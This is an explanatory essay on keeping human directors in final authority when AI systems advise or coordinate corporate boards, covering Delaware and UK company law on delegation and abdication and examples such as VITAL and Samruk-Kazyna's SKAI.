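# Human final authority over corporate decisions when AI systems advise or coordinate

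## What it means for human directors to keep the final decision

A board of directors is the group of people who hold the legal power to direct a company. Many boards now use AI systems that read documents, forecast results and recommend actions, and some companies also let these systems carry out part of the work. Lawyers who advise boards usually accept this as long as humans keep the final decision. How much this condition matters depends on what power the directors keep and on what happens before a decision reaches them.

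### Who decides what in a company

Shareholders own a company's shares, directors govern it and executives run it from day to day. A British inquiry led by Adrian Cadbury, the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992), gave the standard account of how the three divide decisions. Shareholders appoint the directors and the auditors, and satisfy themselves that the company has a suitable system of governance. The board sets the company's strategic aims, leads the company in carrying them out, supervises management and reports back to the shareholders.

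Some people belong to two of these groups. A British board combines executive directors, such as the chief executive, with non-executive directors, who come from outside the company and don't manage any part of it. All of them have the same legal responsibility for what the board does. The non-executives are there for their independent judgment, but they lack the executives' inside knowledge, and the committee thought their effectiveness depended largely on the quality of the information they received. They also have little time. The board of Mitie, a British company, normally meets six times a year, according to its *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2025). As a result, a board depends for its information on the executives it has to oversee, which Bana and Julka, two lawyers at the International Bar Association, call a structural weakness in *The rise of AI board members* (2026).

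No board could take every decision in a large business, so boards delegate. They hand a task or decision to someone else but remain responsible for it and can take it back. The board lists the matters it does not delegate, which are called reserved matters. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Matters reserved for the board* describes a board that controls the business, leaves daily running to the executives, and makes clear which matters only the full board may decide. The 1992 committee recommended such a list for every board and put large acquisitions and disposals at the top of its suggested contents. GBG's *Schedule of Matters Reserved for the Board* (2024) includes the group's strategic aims, business plans and annual budgets.

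### The reserved-power model

A company could extend this practice to machines by letting AI systems advise, simulate or coordinate while keeping named decisions with the human directors. "Reserved-power model" is a convenient name for this arrangement, though it is not an established legal term.

The human directors' final authority most closely resembles a schedule of reserved matters. It also resembles the reserve power of a constitutional head of state, which exists in law but is hardly ever used. The British monarch can still refuse assent to a bill that Parliament has passed, but the last to do so was Queen Anne, in 1708. In Australia, the governor-general, who represents the monarch, used a reserve power in 1975 to dismiss the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, and Australians still argue about whether he should have done so.

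A constitutional monarch who always follows ministers' advice is doing what the constitution expects, because the ministers answer to an elected parliament. But nobody elected the AI system, and company law expects directors to use their own judgment, whether they reach it by careful deliberation or intuition, as Langenbucher (2024) points out in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*. So a board that has approved every AI recommendation for five years cannot justify this by convention. Its voting record would not show whether its members agreed each time for good reasons or had stopped deciding.

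What the AI system does affects what it means for human directors to keep the final decision. When it advises, it produces a recommendation, such as a company to buy and a price to offer. When it simulates, it works out what would probably follow from each of several options and leaves the choice to people. When it coordinates, it assigns tasks, passes information between teams and carries out steps in a plan. *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder kind of coordination, in which software helps the members of a group communicate but contributes nothing to the substance of their decision.

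Directors may keep the power to approve, to refuse or to halt. The power to approve means that a plan cannot go ahead without their consent. The power to refuse includes the override, a human decision that departs from what the AI system recommended. *AI, Boardrooms and the Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Freshfields on the European position, treats refusal as a matter of competence as well as of right, because directors must be able to assess an AI system's results critically and reject them if necessary. The power to halt is the right and the practical means to stop an AI system that is already acting. The European Union's expert group on AI asked for "a stop button or procedure to safely abort an operation" in its assessment list, which Hickman and Petrin examine from the standpoint of company law in *Trustworthy AI and Corporate Governance* (2021).

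A right to halt differs from a right to approve in what happens when the board does nothing. If a purchase needs the board's approval, no purchase happens. But if an AI system is already buying shares in the market and the board can only halt it, the buying continues, so a power to halt protects a company only while somebody is watching.

How the list describes a decision also matters a great deal. In *When AI Chooses*, a fictional case set in 2036 and published by the trade publication GRC Report, a board approves a 15 percent cut in manufacturing capacity. The company's planning system, which has long had authority to choose among operating alternatives within approved limits, then selects four plants for closure, at a cost of 8,000 jobs. No control has failed, and the board formally kept the decision, but no human chose which plants to close, which was the decision that mattered to the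 people who worked in them. The company reached this point gradually. Its system first analysed options, then recommended them, then acted on delegated authority, and each expansion of its role followed good results. Real boards have begun to review which of their decisions should remain human-led, and Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, cites an index in which 49 percent of directors were doing so.

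### Assisted, advisory and autonomous AI

Martin Petrin, a scholar of company law, sorts the possible roles of AI in management by the system's autonomy and by who holds the right to decide, a scale he and Hickman set out using management research from 2016. Assisted AI has narrow abilities and little or no autonomy. Advisory AI, which they also call augmented AI, helps with more complex problems and supplies information and advice that people would otherwise struggle to get. Humans keep the right to decide or, at most, share it with the system. Autonomous AI holds the full right to decide, and it evaluates options and makes decisions without human input.

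The reserved-power model covers assisted AI, but it covers advisory AI, the middle step, only so long as the humans keep the whole decision right. Zheng and colleagues summarise advisory AI as AI that shares decision rights, which is narrower than Hickman and Petrin's wording. In their experiment, ten committees, each made up of two English teachers and an AI member, ranked three student essays by majority vote. A human operator controlled when the AI member asked and answered questions, while a trained model supplied its scores. The AI member's vote could decide the order whenever the two teachers disagreed. The teachers valued its opinion, but it remained a secondary member, partly because it could not follow the progress of the discussion. A board that gave an AI system such a vote would have left the reserved-power model, even with humans in the majority.

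Petrin doubts that companies will stop at taking advice from AI. He divides managers' tasks into administrative work, such as scheduling and reporting, and judgment work, which requires creative, strategic and interpersonal skill and makes up most of what boards do. In *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Petrin (2019) found it harder to believe that machines will never replace people in judgment work, as sceptics think, than that machines will do every task better. He predicted that software would eventually replace multi-member boards entirely. In *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019), the longer article on the same theme, he also argued that the step from suggesting expert decisions to making them is not insurmountable.

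This is a forecast about capability, and a company could accept it and still keep humans in charge for reasons of law or legitimacy. But keeping them in charge has drawbacks. Hickman and Petrin think that human intervention in every decision cycle makes little sense if a company wants efficiency from AI management, and that a human layer with "ultimate" power would tend to bring back the limitations the AI was supposed to reduce. The reserved-power model is a compromise in which the company accepts delay and human error for a short list of decisions and gives up human approval for the rest. The list should therefore consist of decisions where human judgment can make a difference.

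### One purchase, from search to vote

Suppose the board of an industrial pump manufacturer has reserved all decisions on large acquisitions for itself. The company's strategy team wants to buy a competitor and asks an AI system to search the market. The system starts with 300 companies, filters them by size, region and growth, and returns five. Software first shapes the result at this stage, because the directors can later refuse any of the five but will never hear of a sixth company that narrowly failed a filter.

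The team picks one of the five, a rival whose owners want £400 million, and the system values it. The rival earns £30 million a year in cash, and the system forecasts that a merger would save another £10 million a year. If that £40 million stays level for ever, its value today is £40 million divided by the discount rate, which is the yearly return that investors would demand for taking the risk. At 9 percent the rival is worth £444 million, well above the asking price, but at 10.5 percent it is worth £381 million and the pump company would be overpaying. The assumed discount rate alone can therefore determine whether the deal looks worthwhile.

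Bana and Julka mention acquisitions among the decisions for which AI systems can simulate best-case, worst-case and baseline scenarios. The range these scenarios cover depends on what went into them, even though they look like the whole range of what could happen. If the worst case leaves out the loss of the rival's largest customer, the directors will see a worst case that they find acceptable.

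The chief executive then decides what to bring to the board, perhaps after consulting an AI adviser in private. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, argue that such an adviser partly replaces the board's advice and so reduces the chief executive's incentive to share information with directors. Software may also suggest the agenda, including how much time the purchase gets and what the directors discuss first. eWeek's *Using AI for Board Tasks ‘Completely Bypasses the Chair’s Strategic Thinking’*, a report on a Harvard Business Review study, advises leaving the final decision on the agenda to the chair.

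Before a meeting, directors receive a board pack containing the papers for the items on the agenda. The Institute of Directors' *Aye, robot* says that these packs can be unwieldy and that directors may lack the time or inclination to study them. An AI system that condenses 600 pages into eight determines which risks the directors see. Suppose its summary of a proposal to buy a rival gives the valuation of £444 million but omits the discount rate. The directors then cannot see that the rival is worth less than its price if the rate is above 10 percent.

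Meanwhile, another AI system is coordinating the deal. It books the lawyers, lines up a bank loan and arranges a period in which the seller will negotiate with nobody else. Each step is routine and none is a reserved matter. By the day of the meeting, however, rejecting the deal would waste several million pounds in fees and embarrass the people who had worked on it.

Then the directors vote. Some acquisitions also need shareholders' approval, and AI is now used at that stage too. In January 2026 a large American financial institution announced that it would stop using proxy advisers, the outside firms that recommend how to vote on shareholder matters, and rely on an internal AI system for guidance, according to Fortune's *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026).

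Bankers, consultants and chief executives were filtering options and framing choices for boards long before AI. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) lists poor papers, too little time for debate and a tendency to bring matters to the board for sign-off among the known causes of poor board decisions. AI may change this by letting one system do the filtering, valuing and summarising. Three human advisers might have disagreed about the discount rate, which would have alerted the board, whereas a single system is likely to carry the same assumption through every document.

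### Formal authority and real authority

Throughout the purchase, the directors held formal authority, the legal right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over what is decided. In the pump company's case, real authority could have passed to the system weeks before the vote, when it applied a filter or settled on 9 percent.

Automation bias makes such a gap harder to notice. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. A director with this bias accepts the £444 million figure as given, and never asks about the rival's largest customer because the system gave no warning about that customer. If nobody on the board does a review that could have changed the result, the board's approval is only nominal.

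AI can also shift real authority towards directors. Bana and Julka expect directors to use it to study public disclosures, market data and years of old board packs themselves, and so depend less on what executives choose to tell them. Ferreira and Li's argument supports the opposite conclusion. Both effects can occur at once, and which is stronger probably depends a good deal on who controls the system. Directors who can rerun the valuation at 11 percent have a check on management, but those who can only read what management's system produced have another filter between themselves and the facts.

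Human directors keep the final decision only if they can refuse a proposal and know enough to recognize when they should. Suppose a board approves a purchase without seeing the discount rate used to value it, and that rate would have given the board reason to refuse. The board was free to refuse but didn't know it had a reason to. If it sees the rate only after the company is bound to the seller, it learns the reason too late to act on it. The minutes of the meeting would record the same approval in both cases.

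## Delaware company law: what directors may hand over and what they may rely on

Whether a board may depend this heavily on an AI system is partly a legal question. More than half of large American companies are registered in Delaware, so its company law governs their boards wherever they do business. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* contains the basic rules. The Court of Chancery hears disputes about them without juries, and the state's Supreme Court hears appeals. The provisions on boards don't mention AI, so lawyers have to infer how the law treats it from rules about people and from cases about chief executives, appraisers and founders.

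### Who may direct a Delaware company

Under § 141(a), a company's business must be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The words "under the direction of" allow a board to delegate, as long as it directs the people who do the work. A company can depart from this rule in its certificate of incorporation, or charter, the founding document it files with the state. If the charter moves one of the board's powers elsewhere, it must give that power to a "person or persons". Delaware's general definition of a person covers individuals, companies and partnerships, among others, but not software. A charter could therefore give a founder or an advisory firm power over acquisitions, but it has no obvious way to give that power to an AI system.

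Section 141(b) is stricter about directors, who must each be a natural person. This excludes companies as well as machines, and Kazakhstan has a similar rule. Only directors can sit on committees that exercise the board's powers (§ 141(c)), so an AI system can't join one. A director also can't send software to vote in their place. *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), a Court of Chancery judgment, cites a 1915 ruling that directors can't act by proxy, partly because an absent director would not benefit from discussion with the others.

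The statute itself reserves a few matters for the full board. In companies formed since July 1996, no committee may change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or approve a merger or most other matters that the statute requires stockholders to vote on.

Under § 141(f), directors can approve an action in advance without meeting if they all consent in writing. Their consent can take effect on a later event, which must happen within 60 days, and any director can withdraw before it does. If the pump company were a Delaware corporation, its directors could consent to buy the rival if the owners cut their price to £380 million, and use software to watch for the offer.

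### When the report comes from an AI system

Section 141(e) fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on reports or opinions from its officers, employees or board committees. The same protection covers reports from "any other person" if the director reasonably believes that the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care.

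An AI system's valuation of the rival fits this last category badly, because the system is not a person. The company that developed it is a legal person, but its expertise is in building software and it has never looked at the pump business. An investment bank that used the same system, checked the result and issued the valuation under its own name would fit much better. A board might also argue that a valuation saved in the company's files is a company record. A court would probably resist this argument, because accepting it would protect reliance on anything saved there.

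The more promising route is to rely on the officer who presents the report. As the statute is worded, the conditions about competence and selection apply only to outsiders. If the finance director presents the £444 million valuation as her own report, the other directors are relying on an officer, and the statute does not require her software to be an expert.

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on officers and advisers, but only if they do so in good faith. The directors in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) failed that test. Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, had arranged to sell it for $55 a share when the shares were trading at about $38. The board approved the sale at a two-hour meeting after he had spoken for about 20 minutes. The directors had no valuation study and had not read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court, by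 three votes to two, found them grossly negligent despite the high price. The directors argued that § 141(e) protected them because they had relied on Van Gorkom and his finance chief. The majority answered that it covers good-faith reliance but not blind reliance. Van Gorkom did not know the essential terms of the agreement he was describing, and the finance chief had never valued the company. The directors could have discovered both facts by asking a few questions.

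An officer who forwards an AI valuation without understanding it is in Van Gorkom's position. If the officer can explain why the system used a discount rate of 9 percent and how the valuation would change at 10.5 percent, the board can rely on the report. The directors' protection therefore depends a good deal on what the officer knows, even if the system's figure turns out to be right.

Relying on a genuine expert does not always protect directors either. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways for a stockholder to defeat this defence. One is to show that an issue was so obvious that the board was grossly negligent to miss it, whatever the expert advised. A £400 million purchase approved on a valuation with no stated discount rate might come close to meeting that test.

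### The test for abdication

Section 141(e) concerns directors who made a decision with help. Company law uses the term abdication for giving the decision away, which a separate line of cases addresses.

The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). DSC Communications had promised its chief executive, James Donald, general management of the company. If he judged in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably, he could treat himself as dismissed and collect benefits that the Court of Chancery had put at up to $20 million. A stockholder sued, arguing that the board could no longer afford to overrule him.

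The court dismissed the claim, applying a test from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956) that invalidates an arrangement if it deprives directors "in a very substantial way [of] their duty to use their own best judgment". Donald's contract did not do that, because the board could still overrule him and pay. The judges added that every business decision limits later ones, so a company that has chosen to make bricks is less free to make bottles. William Allen, the Chancery judge whose ruling they upheld, had described the prohibition more broadly, writing in a passage quoted by Laster that a board may not abdicate "either formally or effectively".

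The amount a company must pay if its directors or stockholders make a particular decision can therefore matter. In 2023 a Chancery judge let a claim proceed against Masimo, whose chief executive stood to receive as much as $1 billion if stockholders replaced a third of the board. An AI licence that imposed a ruinous fee whenever the directors rejected the system's advice would raise the same objection.

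*Abercrombie* is even closer to the case of AI. Six stockholders wanted the eight directors they had chosen to vote as a block. If seven of the eight agreed, all had to vote that way, and if they couldn't agree, an arbitrator would decide for them. The judge struck down this arrangement. The reasoning did not depend on the arbitrator being human, and an AI system in the same role would leave the directors with just as little to decide.

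Laster also reviews cases about a single decision. In 1949 a board asked an appraiser to fix the terms of a share exchange between an upper and a lower limit. The judge held that the limits were not enough, since the directors had bound the company before seeing the appraisal. In 1969 another board let two officers decide whether to sell all the company's assets at any price above a minimum, and it lost for a similar reason. But a board did not abdicate when its financial adviser recommended an exchange ratio and the directors chose one themselves. Another board did not abdicate when it hired a firm to manage its investments under a contract it could cancel at any time.

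For AI systems, the useful distinction in these cases is between a board setting limits and seeing the result. A board that authorises a system to pay up to £420 million for a rival has set a limit, but it hasn't decided that any particular rival is worth buying. The legislature has since loosened the rule on price, so a merger agreement may now set what stockholders receive by reference to facts outside the agreement, including someone's determination. An AI valuation might qualify as such a fact, though the board would still have to approve the merger.

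### Moelis and its aftermath

Ken Moelis founded an investment bank that sold shares to the public in 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement with him that required its board to get his written consent for 18 categories of action, covering almost everything a board can do. In February 2024 Laster held that these requirements, taken together, violated § 141(a).

The company had argued that every contract restricts a board, so striking down this one would threaten them all. Laster replied that the cases distinguish commercial contracts, such as a supply agreement or a loan, from arrangements for governing the company, and that Section 141(a) restricts only the governance arrangements. By the same reasoning, a board can buy an AI system on whatever commercial terms it likes, but a clause requiring the board to adopt the system's recommendations is a governance arrangement.

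Moelis's side also argued that he merely held vetoes. Laster rejected this description and thought it would make no difference even if it were accurate. A board facing 18 vetoes would be like a management team that proposes options for someone else to approve, and he quoted the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge: "the power to review is the power to decide." This reasoning supports the reserved-power model as a matter of legal form, since it treats whoever can refuse a proposal as the one who decides. But directors may be unable to judge an AI system's proposals, whereas Moelis was a banker reviewing proposals about his own bank and could judge what he was refusing.

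The judgment alarmed companies with similar agreements, and the legislature responded within months. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, in force since August 2024, lets a company make such contracts with current or prospective stockholders. The company can agree to restrict its own actions or to seek someone's consent before acting, despite § 141(a). However, a stockholder can't enforce a term that would be unlawful if it were in the charter. *The "Section 122 Revolution" and What to Do About It*, a commentary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, objects that Delaware's system implies that people outside the board shouldn't receive the board's decision-making power, at least without a fundamental rethinking of the law.

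On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling because the stockholder had waited nine years to sue, which was too long. According to Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, the outcome depended on whether the disputed terms were void or voidable. A void act cannot be made valid, so a court can strike it down however late the challenge. A voidable act is one the company had the power to do but did improperly, and a challenger who waits unreasonably long loses the right to object. The terms were only voidable because Moelis could lawfully have put them in its charter.

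The court did not decide whether the terms were valid. The law firm Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* notes that the court also did not consider § 122(18), because the new provision didn't apply to pending lawsuits. Laster's judgment no longer stands, and his conclusion that the terms were void was wrong. The abdication test in *Grimes* survives, and nobody has overruled the older cases on outside appraisers and arbitrators as a group.

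The law is less settled on how much power a charter can take from a board. In June 2026, in *Dollens v. Goosehead*, the Court of Chancery read the *Moelis* appeal as implicitly rejecting the idea that a charter cannot take certain core powers from a board. According to LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026), that rejection also covered a milder version of the idea, under which a charter could move core powers only to someone who also took on the directors' duties.

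### A board that must follow the AI system, and one that always does

Suppose the pump company signs a contract with a software developer promising that its board will always adopt the AI system's recommendations on acquisitions. Section 122(18) wouldn't authorize this contract, because it covers contracts with stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. That wouldn't change if the developer bought a few shares and signed the same software contract. If the company instead appointed the developer as its agent, § 122(5) would keep that delegation subject to § 141(a). The contract would then have to pass the test in *Grimes*, and would almost certainly fail, because the directors would have promised not to use their judgment on one of the largest decisions a company makes.

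A bylaw requiring directors to obey an AI system would probably be invalid too. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2008 that bylaws may regulate how a board decides but may not dictate the decision. A bylaw could therefore require directors to consult an AI system before any acquisition. An ordinary board resolution to follow the system is less of a problem, because the same directors can repeal it at their next meeting.

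A founder with a large holding might have more success. The founder could ask the company to promise, under § 122(18), not to make any acquisition the AI system has rejected. The promise would be enforceable only if the charter could contain the same restriction. The restriction would limit the board's power without transferring it to the system, so the words "person or persons" in § 141(a) might not prevent it. After *Dollens*, a company has a respectable argument that the restriction is lawful, but no court appears to have ruled on a similar one. If a court found the promise unlawful but only voidable, a stockholder who waited nine years to sue could lose, as the plaintiff in *Moelis* did.

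Delaware also lets stockholders restrict directors in close corporations, which have few stockholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Agreements restricting discretion of directors* (2023), stockholders who agree to limit the directors' discretion relieve them of responsibility and take it on themselves. An AI system can't take on responsibility, so a person or company would have to accept it on the system's behalf.

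Suppose a second board has signed no contract to follow its AI system, but has approved all 60 recommendations the system made in five years. Laster wrote that directors are free to follow the advice of their chief executive and chairman, and that this differs from a contract that stops them from acting. The same should hold for advice from an AI system.

Still, Allen's word "effectively" leaves room for a claim without a contract. In 1987 the Court of Chancery held that a board could not satisfy its duty on a merger by simply deferring to the controlling stockholder. In 2021 it allowed a claim against directors who had allegedly left conflicted officers to prepare a document for stockholders and had not reviewed it before it was filed. Neither case depended on a contract. A stockholder suing the second pump company would have to show what the directors did, or failed to do, before a particular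 vote. That is much harder to prove than the existence of a contract, so the law protects a board's formal authority better than its real authority.

### Informed decisions and oversight

Even when a board has clearly made a decision itself, a court may review how it did so. Directors owe the company a duty of loyalty and a duty of care, which requires them to be informed and reasonably diligent. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by disinterested directors, and they presume that a decision met those conditions until a stockholder shows otherwise. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes the rule as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. Courts apply stricter standards in some situations, including many deals in which directors have a personal interest.

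The Trans Union directors lost this deference because they were uninformed. The pump company's board has its papers and a valuation, so it would be in a stronger position. But the AI summary omitted the discount rate, and a court would probably ask whether a reasonably careful director would have noticed. The rule doesn't require perfect information, and gross negligence is hard for a stockholder to prove.

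*Van Gorkom* also poses less financial risk to directors than it once did. The case frightened directors and their insurers, and in 1986 the legislature allowed companies to adopt charter clauses excusing directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies did so. A director who approves an AI recommendation without examining it is therefore unlikely to pay damages personally, though a court can still stop a deal before it closes.

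Such clauses don't excuse bad faith, so directors can still be liable for breaching their duty of oversight. The duty takes its name from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors. Allen, who also decided *Grimes* at first instance, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. The Supreme Court later confirmed that directors can breach the duty in two ways, by failing entirely to set up a reporting system or by setting one up and consciously ignoring its reports.

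This duty matters most when an AI system coordinates work or acts on its own. If a board lets a system set prices and never arranges to learn whether it is breaking competition law, the board risks a claim of the first kind. If the directors receive repeated reports of violations and leave the system running, they risk the second. *Caremark* therefore gives a board a legal reason to watch a system it can halt. It gives less reason to watch for bad investments, because in 2009 the Court of Chancery declined to hold Citigroup's directors liable on this basis for failing to foresee business losses.

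### Does deference require a human author?

Montagnani and Passador (2026), commercial law scholars at Bocconi University, argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* that AI weakens the basis of the business judgment rule. In their account, courts defer because they assume directors are the "primary authors" of their decisions, even wrong ones. An opaque system can shape the options and the reasoning so thoroughly that this assumption fails, and courts would then be deferring to a judgment that no director had made.

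Montagnani and Passador's example of changing expectations is the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight, documentation and risk assessment for some AI systems. They expect the Act to affect what people think a responsible board should do, even though it does not regulate boards directly. They also worry that records of oversight could replace actual oversight. They think deference remains justified where AI contributes to human judgment without replacing it, and they don't propose new duties or an end to the business judgment rule.

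The best reply is that courts' deference to boards never depended on directors working out the decision themselves. Judges leave business decisions alone because they know less about business than directors do, because a failed risk looks more foolish afterwards than it did at the time, and because directors who feared liability would take too few risks. All of these reasons apply when a board uses AI. Boards have also long relied on experts whose work they couldn't reproduce, and § 141(e) protects them when they do. Few directors could rebuild an investment bank's valuation model, for example. If a court defers to a board that adopted the bank's figure after asking sensible questions, it is hard to see why the court should treat the board differently when a similar figure comes from an AI system.

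This reply is persuasive about boards that ask the questions, but not about boards that don't. The Delaware Supreme Court said in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984) that the business judgment rule has no role where directors have abdicated their functions or failed to act without making a conscious decision. Montagnani and Passador's argument is closer to existing law on this point than it first appears.

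There is still dispute over how much directors must understand before a decision counts as theirs. A banker can explain why a valuation uses a 9 percent rate, and has a reputation to lose if the explanation is poor. An AI system can also produce an explanation, but it may not accurately describe how the system reached the figure. Directors can partly address this by rerunning the valuation at other rates, which tests it without relying on the explanation. A board that does this has a good claim to deference, whether a banker or an AI system produced the first draft.

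### The United Kingdom

In Britain, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one of a company's directors to be a natural person, whereas Delaware requires this of every director. A company can therefore serve as a director in Britain, but an AI system still cannot, because it is not a legal person of any kind.

Section 173 requires each director to exercise independent judgment, with exceptions for directors acting under an agreement, duly entered into by the company, that restricts their future discretion, and for conduct that the company's constitution authorises. A British board that had contracted to follow an AI system might therefore have a defence that a Delaware board lacks, although a court could still ask whether the directors breached their other duties by signing, including a duty of care much like Australia's. Neither exception helps a board that has signed no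 such agreement and always agrees with the system. Its directors may take the system's advice as often as they like, but each must reach their own judgment.

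## AI systems given a place on the board: VITAL, Aiden Insight and SKAI

Several companies have announced that an AI system has joined their board, but a system's title is a poor guide to what it can do. Some only listen and comment, one may have been able to block investments, and one has voted at a fund that owns some of Kazakhstan's largest companies.

### VITAL: a vote, a veto or an observer's seat

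In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invested in young biotechnology companies, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. A British company, Aging Analytics, had developed VITAL, whose name stands for Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences. VITAL compared drug developers using data such as their earlier funding, patents and clinical trials, and estimated which were likely to succeed.

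Accounts of VITAL's powers differ. The BBC reported in 2014 that it would vote on whether the firm invested in a company. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, later described it as a board member with observer status. He also said the board had agreed to make only investments that VITAL supported, which amounts to a veto.

Hong Kong law does not treat software as a person, so VITAL could not be a director or cast a legally valid vote. But the human board members could agree to wait for its approval. VITAL was therefore most likely an observer in law, with a veto for as long as they kept to that agreement. A firm that really rejected every deal its software did not approve would have given that software a lot of power, although critics who dismissed the appointment as a publicity stunt had a point about the title.

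An AI veto reverses the reserved-power model. At the pump company, the system recommends a purchase and the directors can refuse it, whereas at Deep Knowledge Ventures, people proposed investments and the software could refuse them. The humans could still reject an investment, but they could not approve one without the software's agreement. This is fairly safe for a venture fund, which keeps its money if it declines a deal. It would be much more dangerous where doing nothing causes harm, such as when a board needs to close an unsafe factory.

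Kaminskiy credited VITAL with keeping the fund out of overhyped companies that would have ruined it. But he had promoted the software, and nobody can check how the fund would have done if it had made the deals it turned down.

### Aiden Insight and the Lloyds agent

International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, gave an AI system a more limited role in 2024. It created the post of AI observer on its board for Aiden Insight, a system developed by the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. As the directors talk, Aiden identifies the main themes and offers data and possible solutions, according to *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025). It has no vote, so the human directors make every decision.

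An observer can still affect the board's decision. If Aiden produces a figure during a debate, the directors have a minute or two to judge it, and no time to rerun the calculation or ask someone outside the room. If the figure were in the board pack, they would have several days. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chaired International Holding Company and G42 at the time, so the board was getting advice from a product of another company its chairman led. A careful board would keep such a connection in mind with a human adviser, and it matters just as much with software.

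In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board, according to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), which cites *The Times*. Executives and directors reportedly use the agent before meetings to plan agendas, prepare analysis and counter human bias. Directors who receive analysis in advance have time to check it, but by helping to plan agendas, the agent also affects how long they discuss each item.

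Other boards that Birchall describes use AI mainly for criticism. At one company that makes many acquisitions, a director asks it to argue against every deal. This supports the human decision by giving directors reasons to refuse that they might have missed. Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. A board that follows the AI system whenever its members are evenly split has in effect given it a casting vote.

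### How SKAI joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went much further. It owns large companies in oil, mining, transport and energy. Its assets total $96 billion, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). The government is its only shareholder and chooses its directors, and the prime minister chairs the board.

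On September 25, 2025, the government removed one director of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, leaving six people on the board, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). The next day, the government elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board. The fund told the exchange that SKAI was an independent director, meaning one from outside the company's management.

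The fund presented SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum that October. In Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), chief executive Nurlan Zhakupov described the appointment as the point where "technology and people are starting to make decisions together". SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM. The fund gave SKAI internal rules, legislation and the board's documents since the fund began in 2008. The system runs in a closed setting on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a telecommunications company in the fund's portfolio, so its data stays in Kazakhstan.

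A closed setting protects confidential papers but makes independent testing harder. Training on past decisions can help a system flag proposals that contradict them, but it teaches good judgment only if those decisions were good. In December 2026 Tokayev said that the fund had been on the wrong track from the beginning and that its managers had made cosmetic changes instead of reforms, as Ак Жайык's *«Встал не на те рельсы и поехал в обратную сторону»* reports. A system trained mainly on the fund's past decisions might favour whatever the board has usually approved.

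### SKAI's first meetings

SKAI first took part in a board meeting in October 2025, when the directors reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. Its reported contribution was about purchases from Kazakh producers. These had reached 721 billion tenge, up 75 percent from 411 billion a year earlier, under 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). SKAI also forecast that full-year purchases would be well above plan, partly because of an order for locomotives.

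Management could have supplied all of this. An independent director might have asked why the number of producers had fallen from 516 to 497 while spending rose by three quarters. The government's account lists only 414 contracts for those 516 producers in 2024, which looks like a mistake. It does not mention anyone querying the figure.

The way the fund's companies awarded contracts raised more serious questions. Fourteen months later, Kemelova reports, Tokayev complained that 57 percent of the fund's non-competitive purchasing came from deals between its own companies. The fund also wrote the purchasing rules and checked its own compliance with them. Even an accurate total from SKAI for purchases from domestic producers would not have shown any of this.

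According to Birchall, Zhakupov said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at this meeting. Neither Birchall nor the government's account describes how it voted or whether any human voted differently. SKAI could have agreed with the chair every time, in which case its votes changed nothing.

The attendance table in *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, credits SKAI with attending six of the seven meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. The board met in person only five times that year and held its other 16 meetings by absentee voting, in which directors send in ballots without gathering, so SKAI must have taken part in at least one absentee vote. The table doesn't show who completed SKAI's ballot or why SKAI missed a meeting, although a note below it attributes directors' absences to "objective reasons".

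### Whether SKAI could lawfully be a director

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person to be a director. An association of minority shareholders wrote to the fund about this, and the fund replied by citing a separate law that applies to it. Under that law, the fund's board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder, the government. The fund seems to argue that the government may therefore elect any member it chooses, including one that is not a natural person.

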